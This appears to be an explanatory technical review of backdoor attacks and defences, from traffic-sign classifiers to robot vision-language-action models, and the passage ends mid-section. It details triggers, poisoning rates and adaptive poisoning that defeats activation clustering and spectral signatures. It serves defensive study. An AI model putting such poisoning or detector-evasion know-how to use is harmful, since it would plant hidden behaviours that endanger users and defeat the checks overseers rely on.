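# Defences against backdoor attacks in neural networks, and how well they carry over to models that output actions

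## What a backdoor is, how policies produce actions, and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a neural network that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. Without the trigger, the network performs about as well as a clean one, so a user who tests it on ordinary data will normally find nothing wrong. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2017, mainly on image classifiers, and most defences since then also assume a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. Many robots now run on networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output motor commands. A backdoor in one of these networks can make a robot arm drop what it is holding or reach for the wrong object, and it is much less clear which of the classifier defences still work on them.

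### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a network to find US traffic signs in road photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. In some training photographs, a stop sign carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and was labelled as a speed-limit sign. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean photographs. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

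Average accuracy on clean inputs slightly understates the harm to the backdoored network's performance. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a small gain on warning signs partly offset that drop in the average. A user might have noticed the drop by comparing the network with one that had no backdoor, but victims usually don't have such a network.

In this example, the yellow square is the trigger and the label "speed limit" is the target, which is what the attacker wants to happen when the trigger is present. A target can also be less specific. In another version of the attack, the target was any wrong label, and accuracy on signs with the square dropped to 1.3%.

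The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, or M/(N + M) for M poisoned examples and N clean ones. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the attacker's result. For classifiers, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines it as the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. This excludes inputs that already belong to that class, which would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing. The survey cites a face-recognition attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned image in ten thousand, far too few for anyone to find by looking through the data.

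### Two routes into a model

One way to install a backdoor is through the training data. The attacker plants some examples, and someone else collects them, trains on them and installs the backdoor without knowing it. Robot learning is vulnerable to this because developers pool demonstrations from many places. The public collection behind OpenVLA, a widely used robot model, combines more than 70 datasets. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can only publish a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the model that will learn from it. Looking for wrong labels is only a partial defence, because in what Guo and colleagues call a clean-label attack, the legitimate trainer does the labelling and no example is mislabelled.

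The other route is a model that arrives already compromised. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays a third party to do the training, and one who downloads a finished network and adapts it to a new task. To test the second case they retrained their US network on Swedish signs. It then scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while an honest network retrained in the same way lost only 2.5 points. The backdoor had partly survived the change of country. For robots, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, assume a paid training service, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, assume an attacker who controls a base model before anyone downloads it. (There is a third route, which alters stored weights after honest training: *FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attacker who flips individual bits of the parameters.)

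A defender's options depend on how the backdoor got into the model. A defender who trains the model in-house can search the training data for poisoned examples, but one who downloads it usually cannot, because the supplier keeps the data.

### What a defender has to work with

A defender may have the model's weights as well as its training data. The weights let the defender compute activations, the numbers a network's inner layers produce for a given input, and gradients, which measure how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. The defender may also have a small clean dataset, a few trusted inputs that can be used to measure accuracy, retrain the model a little, or set the threshold above which a detector raises an alarm.

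A defender has the least to inspect when they can only send inputs to the running model and observe its outputs. This situation is becoming realistic for robots. In October 2026 the robotics company Physical Intelligence opened a trial service through which customers upload data, fine-tune the company's models and run them from the cloud. Customers of such a service may never hold the weights.

The four main families of defence ask for different things. The table gives their typical needs; individual methods vary.

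| Defence family | Training data | Weights | Small clean dataset | Is the running model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data checking: find poisoned examples before or during training | All of it | Usually those of a network trained on that data | Sometimes | No |
| Trigger inversion: reconstruct a trigger by optimising an input change that forces a suspected behaviour | No | Usually, for gradients | Yes | Rarely |
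| Repair: prune or retrain the model to remove a backdoor | No | Yes, and the right to change them | Usually | No |
| Run-time screening: flag suspicious inputs or behaviour during use | No | Only for methods that read activations | Usually, to set the threshold | For some methods |

For robot models, the clean dataset becomes a set of clean rollouts, where a rollout is one complete run of the robot on a task. *TMT* (2026), a run-time detector for robot models, assumes that the defender has trusted rollouts and can inspect the model's activations, but has no example of the trigger and no uncompromised copy of the model. It counts a rollout as clean if the trigger was absent, whether or not the robot completed the task, so the detector has to avoid flagging ordinary failures. The defender can also run the model in a simulator or a real workspace and watch what it does, a resource with no counterpart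 in classification.

### How a policy turns an observation into an action

A policy is a model that repeatedly maps observations to actions in an environment that its actions change. The most important policies here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and output motor commands. For a single robot arm, an action is commonly a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. VLAs compute these numbers in different ways, and the differences matter to a defender.

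*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of the same name, with seven billion parameters, that outputs actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The method divides the usual range of each of an action's seven numbers into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token, replacing the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The model then generates actions token by token, at about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card. Predicting each number is therefore a classification with 256 classes, and the model computes a probability for each bin, which a defender could use when adapting a method built for classifiers.

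*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that replaces the layer that scores tokens with a small network that outputs the action's numbers directly. Training minimises the average absolute difference from the demonstrated action. The model also predicts an action chunk, a block of several future actions, in a single pass. In the simulated experiments, a chunk held eight actions, or 56 numbers, and the robot carried out all eight before the model received a new image. Average success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model produced actions 26 times faster. However, the model no longer outputs probabilities, so a detector that monitors its confidence cannot be used.

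The π0 family from Physical Intelligence works differently again. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attach to a vision-language model a smaller network, the action expert, which produces actions by flow matching. It starts from a chunk of pure random noise and nudges it towards a usable chunk in small steps. If A is the current state of the chunk, o the observation and v the direction the network has learned to push in, each step computes

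A ← A + δ · v(A, o)

with δ = 0.1, so ten steps complete the chunk. A chunk holds 50 actions, about a second of motion at the model's top rate of 50 actions a second. Because the starting noise is random, the same image and instruction can yield different motions on different occasions, all of them acceptable. A defender who compares two outputs has to fix the noise or average over many draws, or the comparison will partly measure chance.

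Later models have kept this design. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a successor that has a larger action expert, with 860 million parameters, and also learns to predict tokenised actions during training. π0.7, released in April 2026, keeps a separate expert of the same size, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

These differences also limit attacks. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues) reports that backdoor attacks made for token-based VLAs cannot be applied directly to flow-matching ones. In *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on three VLAs, two of the methods could run only on the models with binned actions. Defences are unlikely to carry over better than attacks do.

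Policies with any of these outputs can also be trained with reinforcement learning. The models above mostly copy human demonstrations, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy tries actions, receives a reward for good results, and adjusts. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) applies this to OpenVLA, which uses 256 bins, and π*0.6 applies it to a flow-matching model. This matters to a defender mainly because part of the training data is then the policy's own experience, with rewards instead of correct actions, and there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to check.

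### Actions change what comes next

A classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next image, but a policy's mistake can change what it observes next. *TMT* describes a loop in which the policy receives an observation o_q and an instruction u at query q and outputs a chunk of actions A_q = π(o_q, u). The robot carries out the chunk, which changes the world and therefore the next observation. Engineers call this closed-loop control. The trigger may come into view at any point in the sequence.

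This can both hinder and help an attacker. Robot tasks can run to hundreds of steps, and BadVLA and *Inject Once Survive Later* both remark that feedback tends to dilute a trigger's effect, since a policy pushed off course may detect the error and correct it. But if the effect persists, it can carry the robot into situations absent from its training data, where the policy performs poorly even without the trigger.

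The loop makes it harder for a defender to say which outputs are harmful. Opening the gripper is correct over a basket but dangerous over someone's hand, and a defender often cannot judge a single action without the actions around it. The trigger may also be a state the policy reaches through its own actions, and it need not be visible. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the pose of the robot's arm as the trigger.

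### Four attacks on robots

Four published attacks recur as test cases for defences, because each makes the robot do something different.

BadVLA makes the robot move incoherently and fail its task when the trigger, such as a patch in the image or a red mug, is in view.

GoBA, the goal-oriented attack by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, makes a robot carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. When the user tells the robot to put the soup in the basket, its arm picks up the trigger object, a box with a toxic-material label, and sets it down where the attacker chose.

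The backdoor in *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) causes one wrong low-level action. It opens the gripper within a twentieth of a second of the trigger's appearance, and the robot drops whatever it was carrying.

INFUSE, the method in *Inject Once Survive Later*, also makes the robot fail when a trigger object is present, but its backdoor is in the base model and remains after the user fine-tunes on clean data.

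The success rates of these attacks are not directly comparable because papers calculate them differently. *BadVLA* multiplies the fraction of the honest model's task success that the backdoored model loses with the trigger by the fraction it keeps without the trigger. On LIBERO's long tasks, an honest model succeeded 96.7% of the time with or without a pixel-block trigger. The backdoored model succeeded 95.0% of the time without the trigger and never with it, which gives an attack success rate of (1 − 0) × 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. INFUSE uses the same formula. For attacks of this kind, Li and colleagues use one minus the task success rate, which also counts ordinary failures as attack successes.

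GoBA shows how much such measures can miss. On OpenVLA, its attack scores 99.6% by the BadVLA formula, but the robot completed the attacker's goal in only 58.4% of runs. In most of the others, it touched the box but failed to deliver it. A more capable policy is also better at carrying out the attacker's task, and on π0 the robot completed the goal in 97.0% of runs.

DropVLA counts an attack as successful only if the gripper opens within a short time window. With a visual trigger, its success rate was at least 98.67% when 0.31% of the demonstrations were poisoned, which is one or two of the 432 in the training set. The poisoning rate is about half as large when counted in individual time steps, so a poisoning rate for a policy is hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

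### What a class label gives a defender

Many classifier defences depend on the label in ways their inventors had no need to spell out. Four of them matter for policies.

A classifier has a short list of possible targets. The traffic-sign network had three classes, so a defender who suspects a backdoor can test three hypotheses, one per label. Continuous actions can't be enumerated this way. Even OpenVLA's binned actions allow 256⁷ combinations, about 72 quadrillion, at a single time step, and GoBA's target is a course of action lasting many seconds.

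Labels also divide the training data into groups, and an attack with a fixed target often concentrates its poison in one of them. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes and gives every poisoned example the same label. About 9% of that class is then poisoned, which is enough to show up as a separate cluster or shift the class statistics. Robot demonstrations have no such groups. Sorting them by instruction would not concentrate GoBA's poison, because its poisoned demonstrations keep the original instructions and are spread across every task.

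A backdoored classifier can give the same wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. Under the yellow square, every stop sign becomes a speed limit, whatever the weather or the angle, and that constancy is a clue for a defender. *TMT* points out that a triggered policy need not produce a fixed output across situations, because the motion that brings a hand to the toxic box depends on where the hand is. *GoBA* notes that many trajectories can also complete the same task correctly, so a defender cannot simply measure the distance from the correct one. This difference between classifiers and policies is a matter of degree, though. DropVLA's open-gripper attack makes one of the seven action numbers nearly constant, while the "any wrong label" version of the traffic-sign attack has no fixed answer even though it targets a classifier.

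A classifier ends with an argmax, which means it scores every class and reports only the one with the highest score. If a disturbance lowers the score for "stop" from 0.9 to 0.7, and "stop" still scores highest, the answer doesn't change. Defenders benefit from this because they can blur an input or prune some neurons without changing the answer, as long as the same class stays on top. OpenVLA keeps a weak form of this protection because it sorts action values into bins, and a change smaller than a bin may leave the output token unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 output continuous values, so they have no such protection. Every small change in their computation reaches the motors and then, through the control loop, affects the next observation. A defender therefore has to decide how large a difference counts as a different action, and a repair too slight to alter a classifier's answers can still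 make a robot miss its grasp.

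## Checking the training data: activation clustering and spectral signatures

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, but will seldom find them by eye. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, instead use the internal activations that each example produces in a network trained on the suspect data. Both analyse the data one class at a time, so they are hard to apply to robot demonstrations, which lack class labels.

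### Activation clustering

A backdoored traffic-sign network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit", but it detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first and those of a stop sign plus the square in the second. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations, and used it to build a detection method that needs no trusted data.

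The defender trains a network on all the data, poison included, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, as one vector per example. The defender groups these vectors by class and processes each class separately. Distances become uninformative in spaces with many dimensions, so the method compresses each vector to ten numbers using independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent signals. Six or fourteen numbers worked about equally well. Finally, 2-means clustering splits each class into two groups by looking for two centres that minimise the total squared distance from each example to its nearer centre.

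2-means clustering splits a class into two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three rules for deciding.

The check that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the two groups. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the groups should contain about 10% and 90% of its examples, whereas clean classes tended to split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a fraction p of the class flags any group that makes up less than p of it.

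Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. The example's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the class's score is the average over its examples. A score near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means that the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned somewhere above 0.10 to 0.15.

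In exclusionary reclassification, the slowest rule, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and then uses it to classify that group. A network trained without the yellow-square examples should classify those signs as stop signs. If l examples in the group receive their recorded label and p examples receive the most common other label, the defender flags the group when l/p is below 1.

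On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw images in the same way sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the method's accuracy depends largely on the trained network's activations. The method made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poisoning, or on film reviews where a trigger word marked 10% of the "negative" class.

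The decision rules differed more in how well they separated poisoned data from clean data. Across ten classes, most of them 15% poisoned, l/p was at most 0.13 for the poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for the clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 whether or not it was poisoned. Cluster sizes were also less reliable than expected, since two clean classes split 30 to 70.

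Once the defender knows which class the poison came from, they can repair the model quickly. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training, which took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset to retrain from scratch.

None of these experiments used less than about 9% poison in a class, so they don't show how well the method finds rarer poison.

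### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the same picture of a class made of two populations, but give each example a score instead of assigning it to a group. The defender again trains on the suspect data and takes an inner-layer vector R(xᵢ) for every example xᵢ in a class. Subtracting the class average R̄ centres the vectors. The defender then finds v, the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. (Formally, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.) Each example's outlier score is its squared projection on that direction:

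τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

If ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples in a class, the defender removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from every class and trains a new network on the rest. The defender doesn't need to know which class the attacker targeted, but has to discard clean examples from all the others.

Why should the direction of greatest variation point at the poison? Now let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one. The covariance of the mixed class, which describes its spread in every direction, is

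Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term stretches the class along Δ. If it is large enough to dominate the natural spread, v lines up with Δ and the poisoned examples get the high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this happens when

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² bounds the variance of each population in any direction. At 5% poisoning, the two averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart for the guarantee to hold. At 0.2% they have to be about 55 apart. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, and the constant is loose, but it does show why rare poison is hard to find: the stretch shrinks in proportion to ε.

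The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, marked with a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. In the main results with 250 images (0.5% of the training set), the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.8% before removal. One round of removal left no poisoned images in half of these cases and 57 in the worst. After retraining, the success rate was at most about one percentage point higher than on a network trained only on clean data. It fell to 2.0% even in the case with 57 images left, so a defender doesn't have to find every poisoned example, only enough that the network doesn't learn the backdoor from the rest.

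### What both methods assume

Both methods need the poisoned and clean examples of a class to lie apart in activation space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this latent separability and give two explanations for why it often holds. The trigger has to outweigh the image's other features, so the network may learn an unusually strong signal for it. Alternatively, the network may learn the backdoor as a shortcut largely separate from the main task, so nothing in training moves the activations of poisoned and clean examples closer together.

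Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding poisoned examples is not a well-defined problem without assumptions about the data or the attack. A rare feature that reliably predicts a label might be a trigger or a natural part of the data. Defenders need to know how often latent separability fails, and whether they can tell when it does.

Spectral signatures can fail against very simple triggers. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger that made the model classify trucks as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the defence cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the defence removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones in place. Tran and colleagues had removed similar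 backdoors with 250 poisoned images, but with other pairs of classes, so the outcome evidently depends on details that a defender can't see in advance. Hayase and colleagues also report that activation clustering failed in all of these cases, but their version removed randomly chosen examples from the suspect group, which is weaker than the procedure Chen and colleagues describe.

Both methods also work less well against fainter triggers. Qi and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 images, about 0.3% of the training set. When the trigger was a small patch, activation clustering removed all of the poisoned images and spectral signatures removed 98%. When it was a faint pattern blended over the whole image, activation clustering removed none and spectral signatures removed about half. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that both methods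 failed at a poisoning rate of 0.4%.

Results on other data are mixed. According to *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing detector, spectral signatures removed under half of the poisoned examples on ImageNet photographs and under 30% on German traffic signs, even after discarding 15% of the samples. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) found activation clustering ineffective against all three attacks it tried on models that process code.

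A method that looks for two groups could also fail when the clean data already forms two. In a class called "pets", for example, it might well separate cats from dogs. Both original papers tested for this, and their methods passed. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class and still removed every poisoned image from it. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, added poison made from 4s, 5s and 6s, and sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly.

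Chen and colleagues suggest a reason that matters a good deal for robots. The network has to distinguish the poison's original class from the target class, so the two must look different in the last layer. It doesn't have to distinguish a 7 from an 8 if both carry the same label. On this account, training erases the natural variation within a class, which leaves the poison standing out. The protection comes from the label, so it should disappear in any task where the network has to respond differently to the variation within a group.

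Even in classifiers, the protection is incomplete. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two methods for medical images, adds a rule that treats the smaller group as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Without such a limit, 2-means produces a spurious minority in every clean class. The rule would still flag a clean class that split 30 to 70, as two of Chen and colleagues' did.

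### SPECTRE, and attackers who remove the separation

Hayase and colleagues argue that in most of these failures the poisoned examples are still separated from the clean ones, but in a direction that spectral signatures don't examine. Clean images of deer vary widely in some directions (pose and background, perhaps) and very little in others. If the poison differs from the clean data along one of the low-variation directions, the direction of greatest variation doesn't line up with that difference, and the poisoned examples get ordinary scores.

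SPECTRE, their method, rescales the space so that the clean data varies equally in every direction, after which even a modest displacement stands out. The defender first projects a class's activation vectors onto its k most variable directions, then estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples, and transforms each projected vector h into

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

Statisticians call this step whitening. The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from data that includes the poison. An ordinary estimate includes the poison's own contribution, so whitening evens that out too. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case where all directions look equivalent after ordinary whitening, and the defender could pick out the poisoned one only by luck. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, designed so that a small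 share of arbitrary outliers cannot shift the result far.

The last step scores the whitened examples by

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. At α = 0 the score counts every direction equally, and as α grows it concentrates on the direction with the most remaining variation. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout, because weak attacks left their trace in few directions and strong ones in several. The defender then removes the 1.5ε highest scorers, as before.

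SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 poisoned images in a single-pixel attack. It removed 51 with an ordinary covariance estimate and none without whitening. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 0.4% for every pixel and periodic-pattern attack tested. SPECTRE also correctly identified the target class whenever the attack succeeded more than a third of the time without a defence.

The guarantee for SPECTRE's estimator requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. With 4,096-entry activation vectors, 5,000 images per class were too few, so the method first projects the vectors onto k directions. No fixed k worked for every attack, so Hayase and colleagues choose k automatically by trying many values and keeping the one that makes the removed examples look most extreme. The defender must also estimate how much of the data is poisoned.

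An adaptive attacker can even remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples. Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this for an attacker who controls only part of the data and not the training, but Qi and colleagues found one. Their poison makes the network rely on the ordinary content of the image as well as the trigger, so poisoned and clean examples mix. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each defence removed from CIFAR-10 in their tests, which used 150 poisoned images. The figures are averages over three runs.

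| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Faint blended pattern | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Adaptive, blended pattern | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patches | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. Their target classes had silhouette scores of around 0.1, compared with more than 0.25 for all the ordinary attacks.

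The adaptive blended attack was less effective than the ordinary one, working on 76.5% of triggered images before any defence, compared with 89.0%. Both versions became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images rose to 1,000. Qi and colleagues also found some remaining difference between clean and poisoned images when they drew the best possible boundary knowing which images were poisoned. A better detector might therefore find some of the poisoned images that these three methods miss, but a clean result from any of the three is weak evidence that the data is safe if the attacker knew the defender would use them.

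### What could stand in for the label in robot demonstrations

A robot demonstration is a sequence of frames, each pairing an observation with the action the demonstrator took. A defender can train a policy on suspect demonstrations and record its activations. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot failures, extracts one vector per time step from both OpenVLA and π0. The harder step is deciding which frames to compare with each other. The rest of this part is mostly inference, since there appears to be no published test of either method on robot demonstrations.

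One candidate for the label is the binned action, using OpenVLA's 256 bins for any one of the seven action numbers. The defender can bin the recorded actions even if the model outputs continuous values. This looks promising against DropVLA's open-gripper attack, because all the poisoned frames would fall among those where the gripper opens, and they would differ from the rest in showing the trigger and an object the robot should still be holding. It looks poorly suited to GoBA, because carrying a box across a table involves many values of every action number, so the poisoned data would be spread thinly over many bins.

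Bins also lack what made labels useful. Two frames with the same gripper command still need different hand movements, so the policy has to represent them differently. If Chen and colleagues are right about why merged classes caused no trouble, the natural variation within a bin would remain after training and make poisoned frames harder to detect.

Grouping by task removes some of that variation, since the policy doesn't have to distinguish soup from butter within a group, but it leaves GoBA's poison spread over every group. Within a task, the closest thing to a class is probably a phase of motion, such as reaching, grasping or carrying. Demonstrations don't normally have their phases labelled, so the defender would have to infer them from the hand's speed and the gripper's state, even though people perform the same task at different speeds and in different orders.

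The defender must also choose between scoring frames and scoring whole demonstrations. A poisoned demonstration can be almost entirely normal. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the attacker alters one segment of the action sequence and preserves the rest. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a similar problem with ordinary failures. When every frame of a failed run was labelled a failure, successes and failures overlapped heavily in activation space. Relabelling the frames from before things went wrong separated them more clearly. This favours scoring frames, although the poison is then a smaller fraction of the items scored.

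### Fifty demonstrations, one of them poisoned

Suppose a defender has 50 demonstrations of one task, each 200 frames long, and an attacker has poisoned 20 frames of one demonstration. The poisoning rate is 2% of demonstrations, or 0.2% of frames (20 of 10,000). Rates of this order are realistic. DropVLA's rate was even lower, and in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) redirected a robot to a different task by poisoning five of 500 demonstrations, although their attacker also controlled the training.

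Suppose also that the robot spends 60% of the frames reaching for an object and 40% grasping and carrying it, and that the average activations of these two phases lie a distance d apart. What will 2-means do with all 10,000 frames? Splitting n points into shares p and 1 − p whose centres are a distance D apart reduces the total squared distance to the centres by

n · p(1 − p) · D²

Separating reaching from grasping therefore gains 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × d², or 2,400d². If the poisoned frames lie a distance D from the clean average, separating them gains 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998 × D², or about 20D². The second gain is larger only if D is more than about 11 times d. The trigger would have to change the policy's internal state about 11 times as much as the difference between reaching for a cup and holding one. That seems unlikely, so 2-means will probably split reaching from grasping and leave the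 poisoned frames in one of the two groups.

Each of the decision rules then fails. The size rule would treat the 60 to 40 split as a sign of a clean class. The silhouette score may be high because the phases are distinct, and this would raise an alarm on clean demonstrations as well. Exclusionary reclassification would test a policy trained without any grasping on how well it predicts grasping actions. It would predict them badly, so clean frames would look poisoned.

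Spectral signatures have the same problem, because the factor ε(1 − ε) in the covariance is the p(1 − p) above. The direction of greatest variation would run from reaching to grasping, and the most extreme frames of the smaller phase would score highest. A defender who correctly guessed that 20 frames were poisoned would delete 30 frames of legitimate grasping, which the robot probably needs. SPECTRE's whitening would help somewhat by shrinking the difference between phases, but its guarantee assumes that the clean data has a single bell-shaped distribution, which a mixture of phases does not have.

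Finer groups make detection more likely. If the defender could line up the 50 demonstrations and take the same 20-frame stretch from each, the group would hold 1,000 frames, 2% of them poisoned, and most of the difference between phases would be gone. The distance that Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires would fall from about 55 standard deviations to about 17, and the standard deviation would also shrink. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 1,000 frames carry little more information than 50 independent examples, which is very few for estimating a covariance. A larger collection of demonstrations would help, but it would probably come from several laboratories with different cameras and operators, and each of these could form its own cluster.

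Of the three decision rules, exclusionary reclassification may adapt best, provided that the defender leaves out whole demonstrations instead of clusters. The defender would train a policy on most of the data, predict the actions in the demonstrations left out, and inspect the stretches where the predicted and recorded actions differ most. If only one demonstration is poisoned, the policy could not learn the backdoor from the rest, so the 20 frames should stand out. If several are poisoned, the policy might learn the backdoor from those still in the training data and predict the malicious action correctly. The method would also flag unusual but clean demonstrations, and repeatedly training a large VLA is expensive.

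### Tests on models with continuous outputs

The closest thing to a direct test comes from traffic control. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that drove one autonomous car among 21 vehicles on a simulated circular road, controlling its acceleration to smooth out traffic jams. The trigger was a specific combination of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. When the trigger was present, the backdoored policy either braked and restarted the jam or accelerated into the car in front.

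Wang and colleagues then applied both methods to 80,000 genuine samples and 800 triggered ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. Because the data had no labels, they grouped the samples by whether the car accelerated or slowed down. Neither method separated the triggered samples from the genuine ones. In the spectral analysis, the triggered samples' scores fell within the range of the genuine scores. In activation clustering, the silhouette score was 0.75 with the triggered samples and 0.74 without them.

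The figure of 0.74 for clean data is about five times the upper end of the threshold that Chen and colleagues proposed for classifiers, so their rule would have flagged clean driving data as poisoned. This fits the expectation that a policy's clean activations form strong clusters even after a rough split by action.

The rest of the result is harder to generalise. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose triggers that resembled genuine traffic, which makes the test hard for any method that looks for outliers. Their policy read a few speeds and distances, whereas a VLA reads camera images, in which a trigger such as a red mug may produce a much stronger signal. Their data also came from reinforcement learning rather than human demonstrations.

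Work on regression, where a network outputs a number instead of a class, offers limited help. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) says that a backdoor in a regression model involves all the neurons in the feature layer, which makes it harder for existing defences to detect. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) tested neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures, but did check training data in another way. The network learned to price a type of financial option, and the attacker had planted 2,000 samples with inflated prices among about 210,000. The defender had an oracle, a slow but exact pricing program. The defence started from the samples that the network fitted worst and searched for inputs where the network and the oracle disagreed most. It flagged the training samples around those inputs if there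 were suspiciously many, because a network normally makes large errors where data is sparse. It found 1,823 of the 2,000 mispriced samples and flagged only 24 genuine ones.

A robot has no such oracle, because many different movements can be correct in the same situation. *State Backdoor* tests three adapted defences on robot policies, but neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures is among them.

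A defender can, however, check whether each demonstration as a whole matches its instruction. GoBA's poisoned demonstrations should fail this check, since the instruction mentions soup and the robot delivers a box. The check would miss a demonstration that briefly goes wrong and then recovers. It would also miss the attacks in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), where the attacker adds a visual trigger to demonstrations and leaves the actions correct. Policies trained on even slightly poisoned data of this kind performed almost normally until the trigger appeared.

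## Scanning a classifier by reverse-engineering its trigger

A defender who has a model's weights but not its training data can use trigger inversion to look for a trigger. The defender picks a behaviour that an attacker might want, then optimises a change to some clean inputs until the model produces that behaviour. This search is manageable for a classifier because the list of labels is short.

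### Neural Cleanse

Most inversion methods build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Cleanse*. It treats a trigger as a shortcut. To make a clean network label every road photograph "speed limit", someone would have to alter a large part of each photograph. In the backdoored traffic-sign network, a yellow square is enough. Let δᵢ be the size of the smallest change that sends inputs from all other classes to class i, and let T be the attacker's trigger for class t. Then

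δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i

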